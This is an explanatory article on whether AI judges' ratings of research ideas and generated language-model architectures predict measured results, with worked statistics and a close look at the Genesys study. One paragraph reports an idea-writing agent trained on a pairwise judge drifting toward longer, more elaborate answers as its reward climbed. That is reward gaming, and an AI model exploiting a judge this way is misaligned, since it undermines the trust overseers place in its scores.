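# Do the quality scores of AI judges predict measured results?

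## Ratings, measured outcomes and what it means for one to predict the other

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can propose research ideas, write programs and design new machine-learning architectures, and they can also grade such work. Researchers use the term "judge" for a model that grades work, or "reviewer" when the model is part of a system that generates proposals and uses its scores to decide which of them go forward. The score is a numerical rating of how good, new or promising a candidate looks before anyone has built it. Whether that rating is related to the results once the candidate is built is an empirical question that developers of such systems often leave unchecked.

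Whether ratings predict measured outcomes matters because proposing an idea takes far fewer resources than testing it. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an autonomous research system on three machine-learning problems for about a month. The system generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and found 21 that improved on the existing methods. They estimated that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and they used about 20,000. On a smaller scale, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tried about ten ideas to get one success, and adds that many academic laboratories lack the resources to test ideas in bulk.

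In DeepScientist, a reviewer scored every idea from 0 to 100 on usefulness, quality and exploration value (roughly, how much the system might learn by trying it), and the system tested the 1,100 ideas with the highest weighted totals. When Weng and colleagues instead drew 100 ideas at random for each of three problems, practically none succeeded, against 1 to 3 per cent with selection. That is encouraging, since a 2 per cent success rate would have produced about six successes in 300 random tests. But the comparison measures the effect of the whole selection procedure, including a memory of earlier experiments that the reviewer could consult, rather than the scores alone, and nobody knows how many of the 3,900 untested ideas would have worked.

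### How a judge produces a rating

A judge needs a prompt, which contains the candidate, instructions and usually a rubric (a list of criteria with a scale for each). Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) publish typical prompts in *IdeaScientist*. The model receives the full text of a research proposal and an instruction to act as a senior conference reviewer. It returns a whole number from 1 to 10 and one sentence of reasoning for each of five qualities: actionability, specificity, clarity, impact and soundness. Short descriptions explain the scale, on which 1–2 means "seriously deficient" and 9–10 means "exceptionally strong". A separate prompt covers relevance to the problem, and a program averages the scores.

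A weighted average can be high even when a design gets a middling score for expected results, the criterion closest to measured performance. *Agentic evolution of physically constrained foundation models* (2026) describes a reviewer that scores designs out of 5, with weights of 25% each for motivation and innovation, 20% each for feasibility and expected results, and 10% for weakness. The system discards anything below 4.0. A design that scores 5 for motivation, 5 for innovation, 4 for weakness and 3 for both feasibility and expected results gets a total of 4.1, so it passes.

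A judge can also compare candidates. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging (one item at a time), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (a whole set at once). A judge that compares items doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means, but comparison can cause other problems. When Liu and colleagues used a pairwise judge as the training signal for one of their idea-writing agents, the agent's answers grew longer and more elaborate, the reward climbed to about 0.83, and training then collapsed repeatedly. They went back to absolute scores, which stayed stable at around 0.66.

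"The judge" is a model together with a prompt, a scale and a rule for combining scores. In the project behind *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), the researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 as four different reviewers by giving it four different prompts. Evidence about one of those reviewers would not automatically apply to the other three.

### What counts as a measured outcome

A measured outcome is what people observe after building, running or following up the candidate. For a program, it may be running time or the share of tests passed. For a research idea, it may be the result of the experiment or, years later, the number of citations to the resulting paper. For a model architecture, it is usually accuracy on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) averaged such scores across tasks and model sizes into a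 single "fitness" for each of about a thousand generated architectures.

These outcomes are a different kind of evidence from opinions, including expert ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks the available checks, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests and physical measurements just below, and human judgment and model opinion at the bottom. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) likewise separates experimental validation from feasibility that a model has only estimated.

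However, a measured outcome also depends on how well the idea was implemented. Experts who examined 300 failed trials from DeepScientist attributed about 60 per cent of the failures to implementation errors. A sound idea with a bug in its code counts as a failure in such trials, and a judge that rated the idea highly appears wrong. A rating can therefore predict only the outcome of an idea as carried out by a particular person or system.

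### Consistency, agreement and prediction

People tend to confuse three claims about judges, each of which needs its own evidence: that a judge is consistent with itself, that it agrees with human raters, and that its ratings predict an outcome.

Consistency is the easiest to check, by running the judge again on the same items and seeing whether its verdicts change. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Two widely deployed models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly, with test–retest scores of at least 0.95. Both also had a strong position bias. When shown each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a judge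 can tell which answer is better, since a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly consistent.

Agreement compares the judge's verdicts with those of people. The raw percentage flatters the judge, because two raters who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share that chance alone would give. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues found that the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts on 85 per cent of pairs but reached a kappa of only 0.51. They also ran the judges on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. For that model at least, siding with people's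 preferences was a poor guide to spotting the right answer, and in both tests the answers were already on the page.

Prediction goes further, because the outcome does not exist yet when the judge gives its rating. Chehbouni and colleagues use standard terms from the social sciences. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with another accepted measure of the same thing, and predictive validity if it predicts relevant observable properties. A judge's agreement with experts is evidence of convergent validity.

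A judge can give consistent ratings that agree closely with experts' ratings and still fail to predict measured results. In an invented example, a laboratory has four proposals for changing a small language model. A judge rates them 5, 4, 2 and 1, and gives the same ratings on a second run. Experts who read the proposals give average scores of 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 1. The laboratory then trains all four designs, and their accuracies are 50, 52, 52 and 50 per cent. The two highly rated designs average 51 per cent, and so do the two with low ratings. The judge and the experts read the same documents, and both may have responded to a clear motivation and a familiar mechanism, while accuracy depended on something absent from the text, such as whether training stayed stable.

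Conversely, if the experts are bad forecasters, a judge that disagrees with them may predict outcomes better than they do. The judge still has to be somewhat consistent, because ratings that change at random from run to run cannot predict outcomes.

### Measuring the relation: r, ρ and R²

Most studies of predictive validity report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For each candidate, take the distance of its rating $x_i$ from the average rating and the distance of its outcome $y_i$ from the average outcome, multiply the two, and add up the products. Dividing by the spread of both sets keeps the result between −1 and 1:

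$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it registers only the order of the candidates. If there are no ties among the *n* candidates, and $d_i$ is the gap between a candidate's two ranks, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of predictions $\hat{y}_i$ accounts for:

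$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² equals *r* squared when the predictions come from the best straight line through the same data. If the predictions were made in advance, R² can fall below zero, which means that guessing the average outcome every time would have done better.

The six designs below are invented. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, average 3, and their accuracies average 51 per cent.

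| Design | Rating | Accuracy | Rating minus average | Accuracy minus average | Product | Rank by rating | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 50 | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2.0 | 49 | −1.0 | −2 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 51 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3.5 | 47 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 4.0 | 48 | 1.0 | −3 | −3.0 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 4.5 | 61 | 1.5 | 10 | 15.0 | 6 | 6 |

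The products add up to 13.5. The squared distances add up to 7 for the ratings and 130 for the accuracies, so *r* = 13.5 / √(7 × 130) = 0.45, and R² for the fitted line is 0.20. The gaps between ranks (rank 1 is the lowest) are 3, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 32, which gives ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09.

Design F accounts for the difference. It has the top rating and by far the highest accuracy, and *r* reflects the size of its lead, whereas ρ uses only its rank. Without F, *r* for the remaining five drops to −0.69. Whether this judge is useful depends on what the laboratory wants from it. If the laboratory builds only the top-rated design, it gets the best of the six. If it uses the ratings to throw out the lower half, it discards A, B and C and spends money on D and E, the two worst. None of the three statistics is enough on its own to show whether the judge suits the laboratory's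 purpose. They also can't convert a rating of 4 into an expected accuracy, which requires calibrating the ratings against a measured sample.

### Why human opinion is the usual standard

Developers more often compare judges with people than with outcomes. Chehbouni and colleagues describe correlation with human judgment as the field's primary test of a judge, and trace the habit to early work on summaries and translations, where benchmarks already included human scores. The test made some sense for summaries, because they are written for readers and a reader's opinion is close to what matters. Researchers now apply the same test to judges of proposed architectures, even though an architecture is meant to be run. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, observe that work on generating research ideas typically relies on model judges, which the researchers sometimes validate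 with a small human evaluation.

Studies often rely on ratings because measured outcomes take more time and work to obtain. Experts can score a proposal without running anything, while an experiment needs code, computing time and debugging, and citations take years to accumulate. Liu and colleagues also give a sound scientific reason for hesitating to judge ideas by experiment, which is that an experiment tests the implementer's skill as well as the idea.

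*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewer in The AI Scientist, a system that takes research from idea to finished manuscript, by comparing its verdicts with a major conference's real decisions on human-written papers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69 per cent for older papers and 66 per cent for papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment also reached 66 per cent, but they made different errors. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer passed 52 per cent of those the conference had rejected and turned down 17 per cent of those it had accepted. For the human reviewers, these figures were reversed, at 17 and 52 per cent. The difference matters to a laboratory trying to save computing time.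 The automated reviewer was also judging finished papers with results in them, which is quite a different task from rating a proposal in advance.

IdeaScientist comes closer, because its judges did rate proposals. Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems on the same qualities the judges scored. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at *r* = 0.56, and the top three judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues concluded that such judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

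The comparison slightly favours the judges, because an average of two experts is less noisy than either expert alone and so is easier to correlate with. If a third expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the first two, they would correlate at about 0.63 with the average, slightly above the best judge. The 95 per cent interval around 0.56 is also wide with 50 proposals, running from roughly 0.33 to 0.73. Still, the judges did about as well as one could expect at reproducing expert scores, and that is all Liu and colleagues claim for them. They stopped every system at the proposal stage, so there were no experimental results to predict. The judges also scored impact on the assumption that the proposal would work, using the prompt: "If it works, how significant is the contribution to the field?"

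## A thousand generated language-model designs: reviewer ratings against benchmark fitness

The judges in IdeaScientist rated proposals that nobody then tested. In June 2025, Cheng and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College described Genesys, a system in which one language model proposes a new language-model architecture and another rates the proposal. If the rating is high enough, Genesys writes the code, trains the resulting model and tests it on benchmarks. About a thousand designs therefore have both a rating from before the experiment and a measured result.

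### How Genesys rates a proposal

Most language models are stacks of repeating blocks. Each block takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment, and outputs a sequence of the same shape. Genesys designs the block. It starts from five human designs: a GPT-style transformer, the standard architecture, and four alternatives (Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT). A block consists of smaller units, such as an attention mechanism. Genesys makes 75 per cent of its new designs by changing one unit of an existing design and 5 per cent from scratch. It makes the rest by combining units from two designs. It then bases later designs on the successful ones.

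The proposer reads the parent design, its test results and some related papers, and can search the literature for more. Its proposal must include a motivation, an analysis of the problem, mathematical or logical arguments for expecting an improvement, and pseudocode. The reviewer then does its own literature search and receives the most similar proposals from earlier in the run, plus up to two "siblings" with the same parents. It is told to give a low rating to any proposal that repeats a sibling.

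Ratings run from 0 to 5, with decimals. In the reviewer's prompt, 3 means a good design that needs refinement, 4 an excellent one close to approval, and 5 an outstanding and highly innovative one. The review has to cover clarity, innovation, feasibility, scalability, accuracy and robustness, and efficiency, so likely benchmark accuracy is only one of several considerations. The reviewer is never asked to forecast the benchmark score and is told not to expect experimental results at this stage.

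A proposal needs a rating of at least 4.0 to go forward. If it scores lower, the proposer sees the rating, criticism and suggestions, and writes a new version, with a limit of five failures. Some accepted ratings therefore come from proposals already rewritten to satisfy the reviewer.

### From an accepted proposal to a fitness score

Three more agents turn the proposal into a program. A planner chooses which unit to write next, a coder writes it, and an observer rates the code out of 5 and rejects anything below 3. An automatic checker also tests whether the code runs, whether the model predicts each word using only the words before it, and whether ten steps of training go normally. The system keeps each unit that passes, so a later mistake doesn't destroy earlier work. In a trial on 100 proposals, this process produced valid code 92 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when a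 model wrote the whole design in one go.

Working code can still fail during training. Across the full run, 6.3 per cent of design sessions failed before training and another 9.7 per cent failed during training or testing. Cheng and colleagues count 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 got through training and testing.

Cheng and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train every design at every size, so they used a "ladder of scales" with fewer training runs at each larger size: 1,000 at 14 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 400 at 31 million, 150 at 70 million, 40 at 125 million and 5 at 350 million. Every design starts at the smallest size, and the system mostly promotes designs that have scored well so far. The researchers estimated that the runs at sizes up to 125 million would take about 17 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, with a single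 run at 14 million taking about seven minutes.

The resulting scores go into a single number, the design's fitness:

$$F(B) = \frac{1}{M \cdot K} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$$

Here $B$ is the block design, $D_1$ to $D_M$ are the benchmark tasks, $S_1$ to $S_K$ are the model sizes, and Perf is the score of one trained model on one task. A design that scored 50 and 54 per cent on two tasks at one size, and 52 and 60 per cent at a larger size, would have a fitness of 54 per cent, or 0.54.

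### Generous reviewers and narrow ratings

For each design task, Genesys picked a reviewer at random from four models. All four date from 2024, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. The results below apply to those models with this prompt.

| Reviewer | Share of reviewing tasks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 4.23 | 4.20 | 0.11 |
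| GPT-4o | 20% | 4.22 | 4.20 | 0.13 |
| o1-preview | 25% | 3.64 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| o1-mini | 25% | 3.78 | 4.10 | 0.72 |
| All ratings | 100% | 3.91 | 4.20 | 0.62 |

The overall mean is below the pass mark of 4.0, so these figures must include ratings of proposals the reviewers rejected. Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 because they found that the reviewers tended to be encouraging even when told to be strict.

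Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o barely distinguished between proposals. Claude never gave a rating below 3.0, and GPT-4o gave only five different ratings. The pass mark is about two standard deviations below Claude's average, so Claude must have rejected very few proposals. The two o1 models spread their ratings much more widely and must have made most of the rejections. A proposal's chance of passing therefore depended a good deal on which model reviewed it.

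### What the ratings had to do with fitness

The designs' fitness was close to normally distributed, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Cheng and colleagues compared fitness with three other quantities.

Fitness rose slowly over the run. The text of the June 2025 paper gives a correlation of 0.14 between a design's fitness and its place in the order of creation, but the plot's caption labels the same figure as the correlation between time and the proposal's rating. The text's version fits better with the rest of the study, in which average fitness increased as the search went on.

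Fitness had a correlation of only 0.04 with the cost of the language models that wrote each design's proposal and code. This cost averaged $28.63 per design, well above the median of $16.90, because a minority of designs were very expensive. Coding accounted for $22.54 of the average and the proposal stage for $6.09. A high cost could therefore reflect difficult debugging as easily as careful thought, so it isn't surprising that spending more didn't go with better results.

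The correlation between rating and fitness was also close to zero, but its sign is uncertain. The caption in the June 2025 paper gives it as 0.04, while the text describes it as low but negative. The caption for the plot of fitness against cost also gives 0.04, so the number may have been copied from one caption to the other, though this is a guess.

Whether the correlation is 0.04 or −0.04 makes little practical difference. In either case R² would be 0.0016, so ratings would account for less than a fifth of one per cent of the variation in fitness. A rating one standard deviation higher would go with fitness 0.16 of a percentage point higher or lower, depending on the sign. Cheng and colleagues don't state how many designs are in the plot, but a separate analysis of fitness in the same paper covers 1,060. With about that many, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.04 would run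 from roughly −0.02 to 0.10. The data are therefore compatible with no relation or a weak positive one, and they make a strong relation unlikely among the designs that passed.

A list of a design's units held some information about its fitness. In that separate analysis, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to sort designs into four bands of fitness from these lists. It learned from 848 designs and put 62.3 per cent of another 212 in the right band. Always guessing the most common band, below 0.6, would have been right 54.7 per cent of the time. The improvement is modest, and the classifier missed all eight designs above 0.7. Many of the test designs also probably had close relatives among the 848. The reviewers did not have those 848 measured results, but they had the whole proposal rather than just a list of units.

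### How Cheng and colleagues explain the result

Cheng and colleagues accept that the rating is imprecise and "can not effectively show the quality of a passing design", but they make three points in defense of the process that produced it.

The reviewers rejected the proposals with low ratings, so nobody built them and the analysis leaves them out. These proposals might have had lower fitness than the designs that passed, and a correlation computed only among accepted designs would miss that difference.

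The paper also argues that the coding process already provides some guarantee of quality, because Genesys builds each design one unit at a time and checks every unit. It argues that this guarantee justifies the money spent on design, even though more expensive designs were not noticeably fitter.

The researchers also describe the reviewer as a filter for novelty and for aspects of quality that a simple average of benchmark scores cannot directly reflect. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that proposals written by GPT-4o led to designs with slightly higher fitness, but that some of them were simple variants of the transformer. For scientific discovery, the researchers sometimes preferred a more inspiring design with lower fitness.

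### What blurs the comparison

Several features of the data would make it hard for any reviewer's ratings to show a strong correlation with fitness.

The analysis pools ratings from four reviewers that used the scale differently. A 4.2 from o1-preview was about 0.8 standard deviations above that model's average, whereas a 4.2 from Claude was slightly below Claude's average. Pooling can hide a relation that exists within each reviewer's own ratings. Suppose one reviewer rates two designs 4.0 and 4.1, and another rates two different designs 4.3 and 4.4. In each pair, the lower-rated design has a fitness of 0.59 and the higher-rated one has 0.61. The correlation *r* is then 1 for each reviewer alone, but only 0.32 for the four designs together. Separate correlations for each reviewer would show whether pooling hid such a relation in Genesys, but Cheng and colleagues report only the pooled one.

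Two equally good designs could also differ in fitness because the system tested one of them at more model sizes. Fitness is an average over the sizes a design reached, and larger models tend to score better. With 1,000 runs at the smallest size and 400 at the next, most designs have a score from a single tiny model, while a few have averages that include larger ones. In the final comparison, the five human designs averaged 56.8 per cent at 125 million parameters and 60.8 per cent at 350 million. This four-point difference is as large as the standard deviation of fitness across all the generated designs. However, it comes from the largest sizes, where the models also trained on more text, and the effect is probably smaller between 14 and 31 million parameters.

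Models on the same rung can also differ in size. Genesys adjusts each one until its parameter count is within 20 per cent of a reference GPT model's, so the largest can have up to 50 per cent more parameters than the smallest. All designs on a rung train with the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A design that needs a different learning rate would score badly even if it were otherwise good.

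Most of the benchmarks were also too difficult for models this small. Cheng and colleagues report the trained models' average score on each of 29 benchmarks, and on 23 of them it was within one percentage point of the random baseline. Scores on those 23 differ mainly by chance, so no reviewer could be expected to predict them.

Even a large spread in scores can be misleading. Scores varied most on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. They ranged from 31 to 69 per cent, but a model that always answers "yes" gets 68.4 per cent and one that always answers "no" gets 31.6, so much of the spread could come from which answer a weak model tends to give. At 350 million parameters, the GPT model and one of its human-designed rivals both scored exactly 68.38. Switching from always "no" to always "yes" on MRPC alone would add four points to an average over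 nine tasks, like the one the researchers used for their final comparison.

Cheng and colleagues chose the nine tasks in that final comparison because their scores varied enough to be informative. The highest correlation between any two tasks was 0.35, most were close to zero, and a few were below −0.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks test different abilities. They may be right, but noise would also produce low correlations. In either case, a reviewer would have trouble predicting the average score from a general impression of the design's quality.

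The mean fitness of the designs is 0.61, which is too high to be a plain average of scores on three or more of the 29 benchmarks. The average scores on those benchmarks have a mean of about 0.34, and just one of them, a grammar test, is above 0.53. The plotted fitness presumably involves some rescaling or weighting that the formula doesn't show.

The near-zero correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the reviewers than the number of designs suggests. A thousand designs give a precise estimate of how ratings correlate with this noisy fitness score, but ratings could correlate more strongly with a better measure of the designs' quality.

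### What happened when the search ignored fitness

Fitness was still informative enough to guide the search. Cheng and colleagues ran versions of Genesys with parts removed and tracked the average fitness of successive groups of 50 designs. The version labelled "w/o Exp." (without experiments) chose parent designs at random, ignoring their measured fitness.

| Version | Gain in fitness over the first 300 designs | Designs that failed in training or testing |
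|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% | 8.61% |
| No fitness in selection ("w/o Exp.") | 2.20% | 27.31% |
| No access to the literature ("w/o Lit.") | 3.37% | 7.67% |
| Only the five human designs as parents ("Base") | 0.01% | 21.09% |
| The same, with new designs available as reading ("w/ Mem.") | 2.81% | 23.70% |

The gains appear to be percentages of the starting fitness, since the peak values in the same table make sense only if they are. In absolute terms, the full system improved by about 2.4 percentage points and the version without fitness by about 1.3. By 500 designs the gap had widened, with the full system's gain at 5.87 per cent and the other version's down to 1.69 per cent. After 1,000 designs, the full system's gain reached 7.13 per cent.

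The five best designs from the full run were competitive with the human ones. At 350 million parameters, the best averaged 61.81 per cent over nine benchmarks, against 61.78 for the GPT model. That lead is far too small to mean much, but the result shows that a discovery system can find respectable designs even when its reviewers' ratings barely track fitness, if it also measures the results and uses them.

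The version without fitness scores is the closest the study comes to a search that relies on the reviewer. The researchers mention removing only the experiments and the fitness scores, so the reviewer presumably still rejected proposals rated below 4.0. With that filter and the automatic code checks in place, the search made about half the progress of the full system over the first 300 designs and none over the next 200, so the measured results evidently supplied useful information that the ratings did not.

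This experiment doesn't directly compare ratings with measurements, though. Genesys used the ratings only to accept or reject proposals, not to choose parents, so choosing the highest-rated designs as parents might have worked better than choosing at random. The version without fitness also lost the information about which designs trained successfully, and its failure rate tripled. Cheng and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it's hard to know how much the gains would vary by chance. They also never ran the system without its reviewer, so nobody knows how much of the improvement, if any, came from the ratings.

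## What a near-zero correlation among accepted candidates can show

Cheng and colleagues' first defence of their reviewers was that the worst proposals never reached the experiment, so the correlation among accepted designs may understate how well the ratings predicted results. Psychologists know this problem from entrance exams, where a university sees how admitted students do but not how rejected applicants would have done. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who got in. The defence is therefore reasonable, and standard statistics can show how much of the low correlation it could explain.

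### How precisely a thousand designs fix the correlation

A correlation computed from a sample differs by chance from the one that an unlimited supply of designs would give. The usual margin of error comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who converted *r* to a quantity with a roughly bell-shaped error:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

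The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *z*, and reversing the formula converts its ends back into correlations. If Cheng and colleagues used all 1,062 tested designs, a correlation of 0.04 has a *z* of 0.040 and a standard error of 0.031, so the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10. For −0.04, it runs from −0.10 to 0.02. Because both intervals include zero, the result would not have established whether higher-rated designs tended to be better or worse, even if the sign had been the same throughout the paper.

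The same conversion gives the number of candidates a study needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3$$

An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation requires about 85 candidates if the correlation is 0.3, about 780 if it is 0.1 and about 4,900 if it is 0.04. With 1,062 designs, Genesys had that chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.086, but it had far too few designs to tell whether one as weak as 0.04 was positive or negative.

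Even a large negative correlation may mean little when the sample is very small. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compares human and GPT-4o marking on questions from Japan's national school tests. For the four open-ended questions in Japanese, the correlation was about zero across all models and −0.60 without the open-weight models. The researchers reasonably attribute these results to the small number of questions and the narrow range of scores.

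An equivalence test, the subject of *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, can show that a correlation is negligible. A lack of statistical significance isn't enough, since a tiny study would produce the same result. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin and checks whether the data exclude every correlation outside it. The usual version requires the 90 per cent confidence interval to fit inside the margin. For a correlation of 0.04 in Genesys, that interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09, which just fits inside a margin of 0.1 in either direction.

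All these figures assume that the designs were independent, but Genesys bred new designs from old ones, and a few parents had many descendants. Cheng and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the family tree and found 93 groups, the largest with 269 members. Relatives share code and probably have similar fitness, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated designs. In the extreme case, where each group counts as a single design, the interval around 0.04 would run from −0.17 to 0.24. The right interval probably lies between this one and the narrow one.

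### What discarding low ratings does to a correlation

The technical name for Burt's problem is range restriction. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which the psychologist Thorndike devised for selection on the rating itself:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{u \, r_{\text{acc}}}{\sqrt{1 + r_{\text{acc}}^2 (u^2 - 1)}}, \qquad u = \frac{\text{SD of ratings among all candidates}}{\text{SD of ratings among accepted candidates}}$$

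Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the correlation among accepted candidates, and $r_{\text{all}}$ is the estimated correlation among all candidates. The formula assumes that average fitness rises (or falls) with the rating along a straight line, and that individual candidates scatter equally widely around the line at every rating. Removing the low ratings then doesn't change the line's slope. But the remaining ratings cover a narrower range, so average fitness varies less while the scatter stays the same, and the correlation weakens.

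The formula also works in reverse:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \frac{r_{\text{all}}/u}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{all}}^2 (1 - 1/u^2)}}$$

Suppose that ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with fitness among all Genesys proposals, and that discarding the low-rated ones cut the standard deviation of the ratings to a fifth. The numerator is then 0.30/5 = 0.06 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.09 × 0.96) = 0.956. The correlation among accepted designs is therefore 0.06/0.956 = 0.063, which is well inside the interval around 0.04.

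The fivefold reduction is an assumption, because the paper gives the standard deviation of all ratings (0.62) but not that of the accepted ones, which would have to be about 0.12. The table shows how much depends on this assumption.

| Assumed reduction in the SD of ratings | A correlation of 0.30 among all proposals would appear as | An observed 0.04 would correct to | Its interval, −0.02 to 0.10, would correct to |
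|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| 3 times | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| 5 times | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.45 |

If the reduction was only twofold, a correlation of 0.30 among all proposals would have produced one of 0.16 among the accepted designs, and the data are evidence against that. If it was fivefold, the reviewers could have been quite useful without a detectable correlation among the accepted designs. At a correlation of 0.30, each rating point would correspond to about two percentage points of fitness, so proposals rated 3.0 would lead to designs about 2.4 points worse, on average, than proposals rated 4.2.

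At least half of the Genesys ratings were 4.2 or higher, and a long tail of low ratings produced most of the spread. A fivefold reduction is therefore less surprising than it would be for a bell curve, where keeping only the top tenth reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.4. Because of the long tail, the correction extends a slope measured mostly within a few tenths of a point down to ratings of 2 or 3, and only the assumption of a straight line justifies this.

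The effect of selection also depends on which reviewers gave the low ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could have rejected only a few proposals, so selection hardly narrowed the range of their ratings. Their *u* is therefore close to 1, and correcting for selection would barely change their correlations. Excluding low-rated proposals could explain a near-zero correlation only for o1-preview and o1-mini.

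### Why the correction cannot reverse a sign

Thorndike's formula never changes the sign of a correlation, because both *u* and the square root are positive. If selection reduced the spread of scores fivefold, a correlation of −0.04 among accepted designs corrects to −0.20. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, and a line that slopes down between scores of 4 and 5 also slopes down between 1 and 4. So if the correlation among accepted designs is really negative, this assumption implies that the rejected proposals would have led to better designs.

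The filter could still work in that case if the relationship between rating and fitness is not linear. Fitness might rise steeply with the rating up to about 4 and then level off or dip slightly, as it would if the reviewers could recognise a broken design but could not tell a good one from a very good one. This is plausible, but Thorndike's formula would no longer apply, and the accepted designs provide no information about the steep part of the curve. The true correlation could also be slightly positive, because sampling error makes an observed −0.04 compatible with a true value of up to 0.02.

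Pfaffel and colleagues treat range restriction as a missing-data problem. When a reviewer rejects a proposal, its fitness is missing because of its rating, which is known, so a statistician can correct for this under suitable assumptions. The Genesys comparison also lacks fitness values for a hundred accepted designs that failed during training or testing. Those values are missing because of how the designs behaved, which is harder to correct for. If the failed designs tended to have lower ratings than the other accepted designs, the reviewers had some predictive ability that the correlation leaves out.

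### A conference that followed up its rejected papers

In one study of human peer review, researchers did find outcomes for many of the rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, studied submissions to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning conference whose programme they had chaired. Reviewers had scored 1,678 submissions from 1 to 10, and the organisers had adjusted the scores for harsh and generous reviewers. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up each paper's citation count.

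Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.15. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Among these 680, the correlation was 0.22, with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.29. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

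*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes the low correlation for accepted papers to range restriction. That may be right, but a relation that levels off at high scores would look much the same. Selecting papers by score doesn't change the slope of a straight line, so if range restriction is the only cause, an extra point of score should go with the same increase in log citations in both groups. If the relation levels off, the increase should be smaller among accepted papers.

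Citations were somewhat predictable among the accepted papers. Reviewers' average stated confidence in their reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflected how clearly a paper was written. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about likely impact had a correlation of 0.16. The quality score had a weaker correlation with citations than either, although it was the main basis for accepting papers.

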